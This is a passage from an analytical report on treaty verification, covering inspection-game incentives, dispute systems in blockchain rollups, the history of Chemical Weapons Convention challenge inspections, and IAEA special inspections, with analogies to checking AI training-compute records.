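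For example, let the four outcomes be worth 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0. An inspector that responds to 40% of violations and wrongly accuses a compliant state 5% of the time gives the inspectee an average of 0.76 for complying and 0.68 for cheating, so it complies. If the inspector acts on weaker evidence, it might respond to 70% of violations but also accuse a compliant state half the time. Complying is then worth 0.40 and cheating 0.44, so the inspectee cheats, even though it is more likely to face a response. A state that expects accusations whatever it does has less to gain from obeying. An inspector that hardly ever responds also fails to deter, so the best level of evidence is somewhere in between. According to Lippitz and Strait, only a change in the verification system can reduce both error rates at once.

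They also thought inspections might deter cheating by making it less valuable even when it went undetected. A government that has to keep a weapons programme small, scattered and easy to hide will probably get less out of it. In that case, the right to inspect would do some good even if nobody ever used it.

Cankaya's proposal for checking AI computing records relies on the same inequality but does not require an accusation. In 2007, the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the covert adversary that Cankaya describes. Cryptographers had usually assumed that a dishonest party would either follow the protocol while trying to learn secrets or do anything at all to cheat. The covert adversary falls between the two. Aumann and Lindell's protocols guarantee that honest parties will detect attempted cheating with at least a stated probability, such as one half or nine tenths.

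That guarantee replaces *q* × *d* with a single number that the designers can choose. Under a treaty, *d* is partly a technical matter, but *q* depends on whether a government decides to challenge, so the cheater has to guess *q*. A dispute over a computation has the same weakness, because even if the referee is certain to find the false step once a dispute begins (*d* = 1), a cheater that expects no dispute can ignore the referee.

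### What a record without challenges can reveal

If nobody has ever used a right to challenge, we can't tell from that alone whether it deterred all cheating or whether nobody dared to use it. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal inspection scheme as one that induces the inspected party to behave legally, so even a perfect scheme could leave no challenges on record.

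The threshold formula shows that a treaty can go without challenges whether its members are complying or cheating. Suppose that under one treaty the penalty for an unsuccessful challenge is 3, so members will challenge if their suspicion is above 31%. Everyone complies, no suspicion ever rises above 10%, and no one issues a challenge. Under another treaty the penalty is 30, so the threshold is 78%. Several members are cheating and their rivals are 60% sure of it, but the rivals don't challenge because their suspicion is below the threshold.

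There may also have been nobody to deter. Weissenberger considers an inspector that does not know which of three kinds of partner it has. A "complier" would obey the treaty without inspections, a "violator" would cheat whatever the inspector did, and a "deterrable" would cheat only if it expected to get away with it. The right to challenge changes only the deterrable partner's behaviour. If the inspector is nearly sure that its partner is a complier, its best policy tends towards not verifying at all. As the Cold War ended, some American specialists were losing interest in strict verification, which Weissenberger, writing at the time, attributed largely to their changed view of Soviet intentions.

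A very long record without challenges is some evidence of how ready members are to challenge, because intelligence is often ambiguous and a government that was ready to challenge would sometimes challenge an innocent state. If a treaty has 100 members and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being wrongly challenged, the chance of no such challenge in 25 years is only about 8%. If the yearly chance is 1 in 10,000, it is about 78%. Decades without any challenge therefore suggest that members had very clear intelligence, settled their doubts privately, or would challenge only on very strong evidence. The last of these would also make a would-be cheater more confident.

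The most useful further evidence for separating deterrence from disuse would be violations that came to light later, through defectors, captured archives or a change of government. If a state cheated for years and its rivals' files showed that they had strong evidence at the time, the right did not deter that state, and its rivals had chosen not to use it. Reported violations that led to no challenge also suggest disuse rather than deterrence. After the 2018 chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as "uncharted territory". Finding no violations in the archives would be weaker evidence of deterrence, since the government may never have wanted to cheat. Records showing that officials planned a violation and dropped it because they feared an inspection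 would be stronger evidence.

A change in the rules could also test whether the right to challenge deters cheating. If a treaty made unsuccessful challenges less damaging to the challenger, perhaps by no longer requiring an accusation, members would probably make more of them. If the new inspections exposed violations that had begun under the old rules, the old right had not been enough to deter them. If the inspections found nothing, it would still be hard to tell whether the old right had deterred cheating or members would have complied without it. A government might also respond to a stronger right by closing a suspicious site or correcting a declaration just before the change took effect, which would be better evidence that the right influences behaviour.

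### Dispute systems on blockchains

Some of these ideas have been in commercial use for several years. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers maintain together, and computing on it is expensive because every computer repeats every calculation. An optimistic rollup is a cheaper system that does the calculations elsewhere and posts only the results to the ledger. As in dispute-based verification, a result stands unless someone challenges it within a set period. Arbitrum had about 65% of the market for these systems and Optimism about 19% at the time of *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023).

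A validator, a party that checks results, must put down a deposit before making a challenge and loses it if the challenge is wrong. The deposit corresponds to *f* in the threshold formula. It discourages frivolous challenges, which are costly to settle on the main ledger, but it also means a validator needs to be fairly sure before challenging. A validator can usually repeat the calculation, so it can be surer than a government with satellite pictures.

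The harder problem is getting anyone to check at all. If operators always post honest results, validators never earn a reward and have no reason to keep paying for checks. Once validators stop checking, an operator can cheat. Luu and colleagues named this the verifier's dilemma in 2015, in work on the Ethereum blockchain. It is essentially the inspection game, with the cost of checking in place of the cost of an inspection. *Looking for Attention* (2025) notes that all the work on settling disputes quickly and cheaply assumes at least one honest validator is watching and willing to start a dispute.

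Truebit, an early system for checking outsourced computations, was designed to occasionally require a party to submit a wrong answer and to pay a large prize to whoever caught it. Checkers would then have a reason to keep looking even if nobody really cheated. *Looking for Attention* similarly proposes testing at random whether validators are paying attention.

Rewarding challengers can also cause problems. *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols* (Lee, Nguyen and Lee, 2025) models a system in which an operator loses a deposit if someone proves fraud, and part of the deposit goes to the successful challenger. A dishonest operator can secretly control a second account, use it to challenge itself, and collect the reward. The system still catches the fraud, but the operator recovers part of its deposit and honest validators receive nothing for their work.

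They found that this problem is hard to avoid if only one challenger can win. If the operator sells the first place in the queue of challengers, it can always outbid honest validators because it is paying itself. If an outsider sells it, competition drives the price up until the winner has too little left to cover the cost of checking. A fair lottery among the challengers works better, but the reward has to grow with their number. If checking costs each validator 1 and pursuing the dispute costs the winner 5, ten validators need a reward of at least 15, and a thousand need 1,005. Sharing the reward among all successful challengers makes it easier to protect honest validators from losses and still punish the operator, but the deposit must be large enough to cover everyone's costs.

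Lee and colleagues assume that colluders make up less than half of the challengers, that fraud always comes to light once an honest validator starts a dispute, and, as a simplification, that disputes have a single stage. In practice, a wealthy attacker can try to win by dragging disputes out. *Fraud proofs war* (Donno, 2024), a talk comparing Arbitrum, Optimism and Cartesi, describes attacks in which a cheater uses many accounts to make the defenders run out of money. One honest challenger is supposed to be enough, but may not be able to afford to win against such an attack.

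The record of open challenges is short. Optimism began letting anyone challenge a result on its main network in June 2024, according to Hacken's *Dispute Games & On‑Chain Resolution on OP Mainnet*. Arbitrum accepted challenges only from approved parties until 2025, according to a timeline on longform.social, not an especially strong source. It is unclear how many real frauds anyone has challenged on these and similar systems up to 2026, or how many challenges succeeded.

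Even an exact count of challenges would be ambiguous in the same way as a treaty's record. A small number could mean that operators were honest, that the threat of losing their deposits kept them honest, or that nobody was checking. On a blockchain, though, the data behind accepted results are generally public, so anyone willing to pay for the computing can later repeat the calculations and look for frauds that validators missed. The parties to an AI agreement could recheck declared training runs in a similar way if they kept the records, whereas inspectors cannot go back and see a building as it was ten years ago.

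Some systems no longer depend entirely on a challenger. Base, a large rollup, requires an operator to supply evidence with each result before the challenge period begins. The evidence can be a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the calculation was correct, or a statement from a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that certifies which program it ran. This evidence is checked automatically, and outsiders can still challenge a result that passes. For AI training, zero-knowledge proofs still require far too much computation, as Arun and colleagues noted, so any comparable requirement would probably have to rely on secure hardware.

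### When the challengers are states

The designers of a blockchain can set the deposit, the reward and the penalty for a wrong challenge, and the software collects and pays the money automatically. Nobody can set these amounts for a government. A state that exposes a violation receives no prize, and most of the gain in security may go to other members of the treaty without their having made the challenge. Each member therefore has a reason to wait for another to act. An agreement between two states avoids this problem, but if one state decides not to challenge the other, nobody else can do it.

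The penalties for making a challenge also differ. A validator with an anonymous account risks little beyond its deposit, while a government challenges openly, and its rival can retaliate by issuing its own challenge, restricting trade or withdrawing cooperation on another subject. The blockchain models also deal with collusion by assuming that enough of the challengers are honest. That assumption offers little protection when there is only one challenger, which may have violations of its own to hide.

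Some problems are easier to handle among states. *Fraud Proofs Are Broken* describes how a blockchain attacker, who can create thousands of false identities, could use one to support the honest result and then lose the dispute on purpose. States are few and known to everyone, so the nearest equivalent would be for a government friendly to a suspected violator to request an inspection, ask for access to the wrong building, and let the empty result count in the suspect's favour. Other members would at least know who had made the request.

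Governments also have stronger reasons to keep watching than a small validator that has to pay for the electricity used in checking. They already pay intelligence agencies to follow their rivals' weapons programmes, and would do so without a treaty, so the verifier's dilemma probably affects them less. They have more difficulty deciding whether to disclose what their agencies have found, and rewards for checking would not help much with that decision. Deliberate errors might help a little if two states were checking each other's computing records. Each could plant a few false records and give the other a sealed commitment identifying them, to be opened after the check. Officials would get used to reporting discrepancies, and a report would not by itself imply that the other side had cheated. Without the sealed commitment, a state caught cheating could claim that the violation was a test.

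## Why no state has requested a chemical weapons challenge inspection

At least one member of the Chemical Weapons Convention, Syria, secretly kept chemical weapons for years after joining. The Convention has a detailed procedure for challenge inspections when one member suspects another of a violation, but governments have always handled their suspicions in other ways.

### From inspection anywhere to managed access

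The right to challenge began largely as an American proposal. In April 1984 George H. W. Bush, then vice-president, presented a draft treaty in Geneva that would have required governments to open any site they owned or controlled to international inspectors within 24 hours of a request, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union accepted the principle of mandatory inspection in 1987, which few people had expected. American and British officials then had to consider more carefully what foreign inspectors might see at their own secret sites. In 1991 the United States, Britain, Australia and Japan proposed giving the inspected state more time and more control over access, and the treaty that states signed in January 1993 broadly follows that approach.

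Britain held practice inspections at its own government sites to learn how to admit inspectors without revealing secrets. John Walker, a British official, told Tucker's 2002 workshop that the owners of even the most sensitive building could allow some access if they prepared the site carefully.

Article IX of the Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and Part X of its Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, contain the rules. Both are on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. The rules cover private sites as well as public ones, but inspectors may have to wait much longer and may see much less than under the 1984 draft.

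### The procedure hour by hour

To start a challenge inspection, a government sends a request to the OPCW's Director-General and 41-state Executive Council. The government must name the state to be inspected, the point of entry (usually an international airport), the size and type of the site, and the observer it wants to send. It must also provide "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the inspectors arrive, which preserves some surprise.

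The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the Convention. Stopping it requires a three-quarters majority of all members, or 31 votes, and the accuser and the accused cannot take part in the decision. As Tucker pointed out, a member that is absent or excluded therefore in effect helps the inspection go ahead.

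Most of the later deadlines run from the inspectors' arrival at the point of entry. The table gives the longest times the treaty allows for an undeclared site.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 1 hour of the request | The Director-General acknowledges it |
| Within 12 hours of the request | The Council may vote to stop the inspection |
| At least 12 hours before arrival | The Director-General tells the inspected state which site the inspectors will visit |
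| Hour 0 | The inspectors arrive at the point of entry and present their mandate |
| By hour 12 | The inspected state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| By hour 24 | The state accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another that contains all of it |
| By hour 36 | The state brings the inspectors to the perimeter, where they start watching the exits and may take samples outside |
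| Up to 72 hours after that | The two sides negotiate the perimeter; if they fail to agree, the state's version applies |
| By hour 108 | The inspectors go inside the requested perimeter |
| Up to 84 hours | The inspection takes place, and can last longer only if the state agrees |
| 72 hours after the team's return | The inspectors submit a preliminary report |
| 20 and 30 days after the inspection | The inspectors complete a draft report and then a final one |

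Challenge inspections are slowest at undeclared sites, the ones negotiators most wanted them to reach. A state that gets the minimum notice and uses all the time it is allowed has 120 hours (five days) between learning which undeclared site will be inspected and letting inspectors in. At declared sites, inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and at most of these sites they can enter after a briefing of no more than three hours.

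The state also has time to move things off the site. With the minimum notice, it has 24 hours before it must record any traffic leaving, and for up to another 24 hours the only records may be its own. According to Tucker, the OPCW thought in 2002 that this self-monitoring had no credibility. Once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can check departing trucks but not people or private cars. In one trial inspection at a chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a change of shift, and the inspectors had to concentrate on tankers and trucks carrying drums.

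Inside the site, managed access allows the state to remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or limit chemical analysis to checking whether listed chemicals are present. The state may also offer a random selection of rooms instead of all of them and, in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. In return, it must allow as much access as it can and make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it has protected is unrelated to the suspicion. Part X forbids the state from invoking national security to hide a violation.

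Inspectors may find it hard to tell a legitimate secret from a violation. In the imaginary inspection at Tucker's workshop, the host let the team into five of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If one room had held all the evidence, the team would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it. Some experts thought the inspectors should first have walked through the building with every door open and then picked the five rooms themselves.

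Chemical analysis has similar limits. The OPCW's staff estimated at the time that they could collect and analyse at most seven samples on site during an inspection. To protect trade secrets, their equipment uses software that hides part of the result. The strictest setting shows only whether one of the most tightly controlled chemicals is present, so the chemist can't judge how good the match is or even whether the equipment is working. The software also checks only for chemicals that the Convention lists, so inspectors would have to send a sample that might contain a new nerve agent to an outside laboratory.

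After the inspection, the Council considers whether the inspected state broke the Convention, whether the request was within the Convention's scope, and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the Council finds abuse, it must consider charging the accuser some of the cost.

Article IX gives a member ten days to answer when another member asks it, directly or through the Council, to explain something suspicious. China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust such consultations before it requests an inspection. The European Union disagrees, and the drafting history supports its position. Greengarden explains that negotiators replaced a requirement that members "shall make every effort" to consult with a provision that they "should, whenever possible" consult. An accused government could still use the dispute to argue that a request is premature.

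### Rehearsals and readiness

According to the OPCW, no member requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025. Members also did not request an investigation of alleged use, the Convention's other formal procedure, which sends inspectors to places where someone may have used chemical weapons. There is no sign that any member had requested either one by December 2026. At the members' annual conference in November, governments that accused Russia of violations called for another kind of investigation instead.

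Inspectors and governments have rehearsed challenge inspections many times. By 2002, Tucker reported, at least eight countries had held trials, including Brazil, India, Pakistan, South Africa and the United States. These trials used teams of about ten, while the workshop's scenario for a large chemical complex called for 30. They also exposed ordinary problems. In Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood about three quarters of what they heard. In a British exercise, the person playing the accusing country's observer was told to collect intelligence. The hosts confined him to a small room, so he called a press conference and accused them of hiding something.

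The OPCW has continued this training. In December 2024 it held a workshop for 16 people on the two unused procedures, and in May 2025 it sent 13 inspectors to Slovakia to practise complex scenarios with real chemical agents. Many governments are less prepared. By May 2025, 51 of the Convention's 193 members had not designated a point of entry, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

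The OPCW is also short of money. Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reports that in October 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, warned members that it was running out because they, and the United States in particular, had not paid their dues on time. These conditions would make a large inspection difficult. But the missing arrangements are probably more a result of the lack of requests than a cause of it, since a government has little reason to assign radio frequencies for an inspection nobody expects.

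### The accusations against Iran

In 2000 the United States publicly alleged that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and had several thousand metric tons of chemical agent, some of it already in weapons. Iran denied this. Negotiators had created the right to request a challenge inspection with illegal stockpiles of that size in mind.

Jonathan Tucker, who edited the workshop's proceedings, suggested that American officials may have avoided requesting an inspection because they did not want to reveal the intelligence behind their accusation against Iran. The public accusation remained unresolved because, without a request, Iran did not have to open a site and the United States did not have to support its claim with evidence.

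### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria joined the Convention only in September 2013, so other members had no right to challenge it before then. A sarin attack on 21 August had killed more than 1,400 people, by the American government's count. President Obama threatened military action, and Russia urged Syria to join the Convention to prevent it. Syria declared 1,308 metric tons of chemical weapons. Under a plan that Russia and the United States negotiated and the UN Security Council endorsed, it also had to give inspectors immediate and unfettered access to any site. On paper, this gave inspectors stronger rights than a challenge inspection would have, and no government had to make a new accusation for them to use those rights.

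The last of Syria's declared weapons left the country in June 2014, but chemical attacks continued, mostly with chlorine. Chlorine has many civilian uses, and the Convention treats it as a chemical weapon only when someone intends to use it as one. In 2014 the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether attacks had taken place. Its members visited sites when they could, took environmental and medical samples, and interviewed witnesses. They had no mandate to say who was responsible. Greengarden thinks the OPCW created the mission partly to avoid waiting for Syria to request an investigation into attacks on its own people.

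Two other bodies investigated who was responsible. In 2015 the Security Council created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which the OPCW and the UN ran. It found that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons, and Russia later vetoed an extension of its mandate. In 2018 the OPCW created its own Investigation and Identification Team, which did not depend on the Security Council. The team found that both Syrian government forces and Islamic State had used banned weapons, according to a Reuters report reprinted in CBW Magazine (2025).

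OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank. The investigators' work had led to findings and a penalty without a challenge inspection, although they had not found everything Syria was hiding.

After rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government began to cooperate. Syria had declared 26 sites, but a year after the overthrow a UN official told the Security Council that more than 100 others might have been involved (United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*). In August 2025 chemical weapons experts from the old regime told the OPCW about undeclared items at one location, some of which might count as chemical weapons. Inspectors could not visit until 2026 because the area was unsafe, according to the OPCW (2026). In May 2026 they confirmed the discovery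 of dozens of munitions that Assad had hidden.

In June 2026 Syria amended its declaration to add facilities, materials and munitions that Assad's government had left out, according to the Syrian Network for Human Rights. At the end of that month, 19 of the OPCW's 26 questions about the declaration were still open. According to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Syria destroyed 42 munitions under supervision in August and had regained its rights in the OPCW by October.

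For more than eleven years, any member could have challenged Syria. That did not deter Assad from keeping concealed weapons, although it may have affected how many he kept or where he put them. It's much less certain that a challenge would have exposed them, because a request has to name a site, and some of the most useful information came from insiders who talked only after the government had fallen.

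### Whether a challenge should have come before the 2018 air strikes

On 7 April 2018 a helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on a building in Douma, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired more than 100 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, argued in 2020 that the three states should have requested a challenge inspection instead.

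His main example is the Barzah research centre near Damascus, which the allies targeted with 76 of the missiles. OPCW inspectors had visited it twice in 2017 under a special decision of the Executive Council. Their samples from the second visit, in November, contained no chemicals on the Convention's lists, and they saw nothing that broke the rules. The United States evidently believed otherwise. Greengarden reasons that if it had enough intelligence to aim missiles at the site, it also had enough to draw the perimeter for an inspection.

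He also explains why another inspection might have found what the earlier ones missed. Syria learned of the first visit on 19 January 2017, postponed it on security grounds, and let the inspectors in more than five weeks later, but they did not see every area. A challenge inspection would have given Syria days of notice instead of weeks, and inspectors would have watched the exits. An American observer could have followed the work if Syria had agreed. Inspectors could also have looked for unexplained stocks of chlorine, which is not on the Convention's lists.

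Greengarden answers several objections to requesting an inspection in Syria. He thinks the Council would have let it go ahead, because at least 12 of its 41 members had condemned Syria's attacks and supported the strikes, and 11 are enough to block a vote to stop an inspection. The accusers could have relied on the many public videos of attacks instead of secret intelligence. If the inspectors had found nothing, members could have made another request later, since the Convention doesn't limit the number of requests. He concedes that Syria might have refused access, which would have damaged the whole system.

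His answer on retaliation is weaker. He suggests that several states make the request together, so that Syria would have no obvious target, and expects the Council to stop any retaliatory request as frivolous. But the voting rule that protected the allies' request would also have protected Syria's. The Council would have needed 31 votes to stop an inspection of an American site, and the United States could not have taken part in the decision. The videos are also less useful than he implies, because they might show that someone had dropped chlorine on Douma, but not what was in a laboratory at Barzah.

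Timing would also have been a problem. If the inspectors had landed on 10 April and Barzah had counted as undeclared, Syria could lawfully have kept them out until 14 April, the day of the strikes. The allies would have had to postpone military action, perhaps for weeks, to wait for a report. Greengarden would probably not see this delay as a drawback, since he doubts that the strikes were legal and points out that earlier strikes in 2017 had not stopped the attacks.

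The disagreement is partly about the purpose of the strikes. The Pentagon described them as a justified response to Syria's continued use of chemical weapons. An inspection of Barzah could have tested the claim that Syria was developing such weapons there, but it could not have punished the attack on Douma. A government that had already decided to punish Syria would have gained little from an inspection except perhaps more international support, and it might have lost some support if the inspectors had found nothing.

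Greengarden also argued that it was not too late for a challenge in 2020, because American officials believed Syria had scattered chemicals far beyond the three targets. The discoveries since Assad's fall show he was right that there was something left to find.

### Salisbury, Navalny and Ukraine

The later accusations against Russia mostly concern the use of chemical weapons. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. A British woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same poison. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. Britain invited the OPCW to take its own samples in England instead of requesting a challenge inspection in Russia. The OPCW's laboratories independently confirmed the British identification of the chemical but did not say who had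 made or used it, and the inspectors learned nothing about where it came from.

Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, fell ill in Russia in August 2020 and went to Germany for treatment. The OPCW helped Germany too, and OPCW laboratories found a nerve agent of the Novichok family. In October 2021, 45 OPCW members questioned Russia under the ten-day procedure. Russia responded with questions of its own, and the exchange did not resolve the dispute.

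Russia had also invited OPCW experts to visit. TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons* reports that Fernando Arias, then Director-General, said the visit had not taken place because Russia's conditions were stricter than those of other countries. A technical visit requires the host's consent, so the OPCW could not insist. In a challenge inspection, Russia could have negotiated over access but would have had no legal right to keep the inspectors out.

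Ukraine alleges far more violations. Its government says it has documented more than 14,000 cases since 2022 in which Russian forces used munitions containing tear gas or other toxic chemicals. The Convention bans tear gas as a method of warfare, although police may use it. In July 2025 Ukraine asked for an OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. Arias told it to discuss the idea with other members because a majority might have to approve. By March 2026 the OPCW had offered technical expertise for an investigation led by Ukraine, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

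Ukraine published its report that November. It focused on a September 2024 incident in which Ukrainian soldiers collected samples after a drone dropped a grenade into their trench. Laboratories approved by the OPCW found CS, a common tear gas. Officials from 34 countries and the European Union then called on Russia to stop and asked the OPCW to identify the perpetrators (The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*). Britain made the same request in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

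Russia's representative called the accusations baseless and accused Ukraine of using toxic chemicals itself. TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis* reports that Russia had made its own request for OPCW technical assistance in July 2025. Ukraine has obtained laboratory confirmation and considerable diplomatic support, but as of late November the OPCW had not formally identified anyone as responsible.

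A challenge inspection might not have helped much. Ukraine could have named a depot in Russia or in territory under Russian control, but tear gas found there might have been meant for police. The best evidence of its use in war was in the trench, where Ukraine could collect it without anyone's permission.

### How well the proposed reasons fit

Diplomats and scholars have suggested several reasons why nobody requests a challenge inspection, and these cases support some of them better than others.

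The record fits quite well with the explanation that states fear an inspection would find nothing. Britain, Germany and Ukraine asked the OPCW for help when there was already physical evidence to test, so they ran little risk of embarrassment. The United States apparently had no such evidence from Iran and did not ask for inspectors. Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, warned that if the OPCW went into Syria and found nothing, Russia would use the result to discredit it. The visits to Barzah show how this can happen, since Greengarden himself cites their clean 2017 results as a reason to question the strikes.

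The United States may have been cautious over Iran because it wanted to protect its intelligence sources. The Convention sets no standard of proof, and the experts at Tucker's workshop thought that an accuser need not reveal its sources. But inspectors need precise information to know where to look, and the experts expected anything given to the Council to leak. Protecting sources doesn't explain the lack of a request over Barzah, because the OPCW already knew about the site and the United States was about to identify it as a suspected weapons facility by bombing it.

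Russia would probably answer a request for a challenge inspection with one of its own. It answered the questions about Navalny with its own questions, and within weeks of Ukraine's request for an investigation, it too asked the OPCW for help. It is harder to show that the risk of retaliation has stopped any state from requesting a challenge inspection. Western governments used the milder procedures even though Russia was likely to respond in kind, but they would find a list of questions much easier to tolerate than inspectors at a military laboratory.

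Russia would have needed 30 other members of the Executive Council to vote with it to stop a challenge inspection in Syria. Russia could help Syria more in the Security Council, where it could veto sanctions on its own, so the accusers had reason to doubt that an inspection would lead to anything. When Russia is the accused, it has even less protection in the Executive Council. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat there, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body*. *Ukraine elected to Organization for Prohibition of Chemical Weapons* reports that Ukraine has a seat until 2028. Fear of losing the vote is a poor explanation, because no state has requested a challenge inspection of Russia even though Russia would be most unlikely to find the 31 votes to stop one.

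The chance to move evidence matters more for some violations than for others. Five days is plenty of time to move a few dozen munitions, and a private car can carry documents past the inspectors. Chemical traces are harder to remove. Forensic scientists found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in Iraq more than four years after Iraqi planes had bombed it. Chlorine disperses quickly, but it can leave unusual compounds in wood, concrete and soil. An accuser could therefore reasonably expect a challenge to be more useful at a factory than at a storage site.

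The best-supported explanation is that governments had easier alternatives. The OPCW notes that members have asked it for special missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and Britain, but have never used either formal procedure. It believes negotiators designed those procedures for a different security environment. A government can invite the OPCW to its own territory without naming a site in another country or facing a vote to stop the inspection. If the results are disappointing, the government has not formally accused anyone.

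These substitutes work best when someone has used a chemical weapon and left evidence the accuser can reach, and are much less useful against secret production or storage. Syria admitted inspectors under threat of attack, and gave them much wider access only after its government fell. Nobody found a comparable substitute for inspecting the stockpile that the United States believed Iran had. An undeclared AI training run would be more like the Iranian case, because it would leave no poisoned victim or contaminated trench for another government to sample.

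## What happened when the IAEA asked for special inspections

Governments that suspected Iran or Syria of hiding chemical weapons would have had to accuse them formally to get a challenge inspection. Under nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's own officials can request a special inspection without any government making an accusation. Even so, the agency has rarely used this power. The two recorded cases are Romania in 1992, which requested the inspection itself, and North Korea in 1993, which refused one.

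### How the agency can seek a special inspection

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every member except the five recognised nuclear powers to accept IAEA inspections. Each inspected state signs a safeguards agreement based on a standard text, INFCIRC/153. Paragraph 73 of that text allows special inspections, and paragraph 77 sets out the procedure. North Korea's agreement used the same numbering, and the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) quotes the wording.

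Under paragraph 73, the IAEA can make a special inspection to check a special report or because the state has provided inadequate information. An inspection counts as special if it exceeds the routine number of inspections, or if it covers information or places that routine inspectors have no right to see.

Under paragraph 77, the agency and the state must first consult, and the agency can then obtain the extra access "in agreement with" the state. If they disagree, they can use a dispute settlement procedure, but the agency's Board of Governors doesn't have to wait for it to finish. If the Board decides that access is "essential and urgent" to verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material, it can call on the state to provide access without delay.

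The Director General and his staff judge whether the information is adequate and request the inspection. The Board of 35 member states then decides whether to insist on it. If the state still refuses, the Board can report it to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot enter by force. The procedure also lacks the hour-by-hour deadlines of a chemical weapons challenge inspection.

The IAEA's power to conduct special inspections was a compromise. Dembinski (1995), in *North Korea, IAEA Special Inspections, and the Future of the Nonproliferation Regime*, explains that the NPT's drafters were thinking mainly of industrial countries in Europe and East Asia. West European governments, notably Germany's, resisted strict controls, and nobody expected them to make nuclear weapons in secret, so routine inspections concentrated on declared plants. The United States managed to add two paragraphs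 on special inspections, but the agency did not use them for two decades.

Hans Blix, then Director General, raised the subject of special inspections with the Board in February 1991. Algeria, Cuba, India, Iran, Mexico, North Korea and Pakistan resisted. Over the following months, inspectors in Iraq, working under a Security Council mandate after the Gulf War, exposed a secret nuclear weapons programme that routine inspections had missed. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency had the right to make special inspections.

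The Board's confirmation left room for argument. According to Dembinski, Blix believed he had a comprehensive right, but the Board had not explicitly said so. The Board also said that special inspections should take place "in rare occasions only" (Heinonen 2010). In *The Case for an Immediate IAEA Special Inspection in Syria*, Olli Heinonen, who had just left his post as head of the agency's safeguards department, complained that some people took this to mean the agency need never use the power. He argued that special inspections are rare only because most states comply, and that the Board's wording should not stop the agency from making one when needed.

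### Romania asked for its own inspection

In May 1992 the Romanian government told the IAEA that it had discovered a small undeclared experiment from December 1985. Scientists working under the communist dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had separated plutonium from used nuclear fuel in a laboratory. The new government filed a special report and asked the agency to verify it with a special inspection.

In June, Blix told the Board that Romania had broken its safeguards agreement. The Board passed no resolution. Its chair referred to non-compliance "by the former regime", and the Board informed the Security Council only "for information purposes", according to Heinonen's 2020 study for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards*.

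Romania's new leaders had little to fear from the inspection, since any blame would fall on the government Romanians had overthrown. The case shows that a special inspection need not be hostile, but it is almost no evidence of whether the IAEA will confront a state that wants to keep inspectors out.

### North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. The following month it declared its nuclear material, and inspectors began checking the declaration. North Korea said it had reprocessed used fuel (separated out the plutonium) only once. According to Dembinski, it said it had obtained about 90 grams of plutonium in 1990 from a defective fuel rod.

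The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the liquid waste left over from reprocessing. Plutonium comes in several isotopes, forms of the element with different atomic weights, and their proportions depend on how long the fuel was in the reactor. If the plutonium and the waste had come from the same batch of fuel, the proportions should have matched, but they did not.

Inspectors also collected tiny particles that remained in the plant after the North Koreans had cleaned it. Plutonium-241 slowly decays into americium. Reprocessing removes the existing americium, so the amount in a sample shows roughly when someone separated the plutonium. About 5% of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year, and about 14% in the first three. Dembinski reports that the analysis pointed to reprocessing in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

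The agency had therefore shown from declared material alone that the declaration was wrong. This is much like a dispute over whether the records of a declared training run match. But the samples could not show how much plutonium North Korea had left out. The agency said there might be "grams or kilograms" more. American officials suspected that North Korea had replaced the reactor's entire core in 1989, which could have yielded about 15 kilograms, enough for two bombs.

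To settle the question, the agency needed to examine waste that North Korea had not declared. The United States gave it intelligence about two suspected waste stores at the Nyongbyon nuclear complex. One was the basement of a building with a military use above ground. Agency officials had visited it in September 1992 but had seen only the upper floor. At the other site, Dembinski writes, the North Koreans had covered a storage building with earth and plants. They had also set up a third store of harmless waste to distract the inspectors.

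### The demand, the refusal and the 1994 settlement

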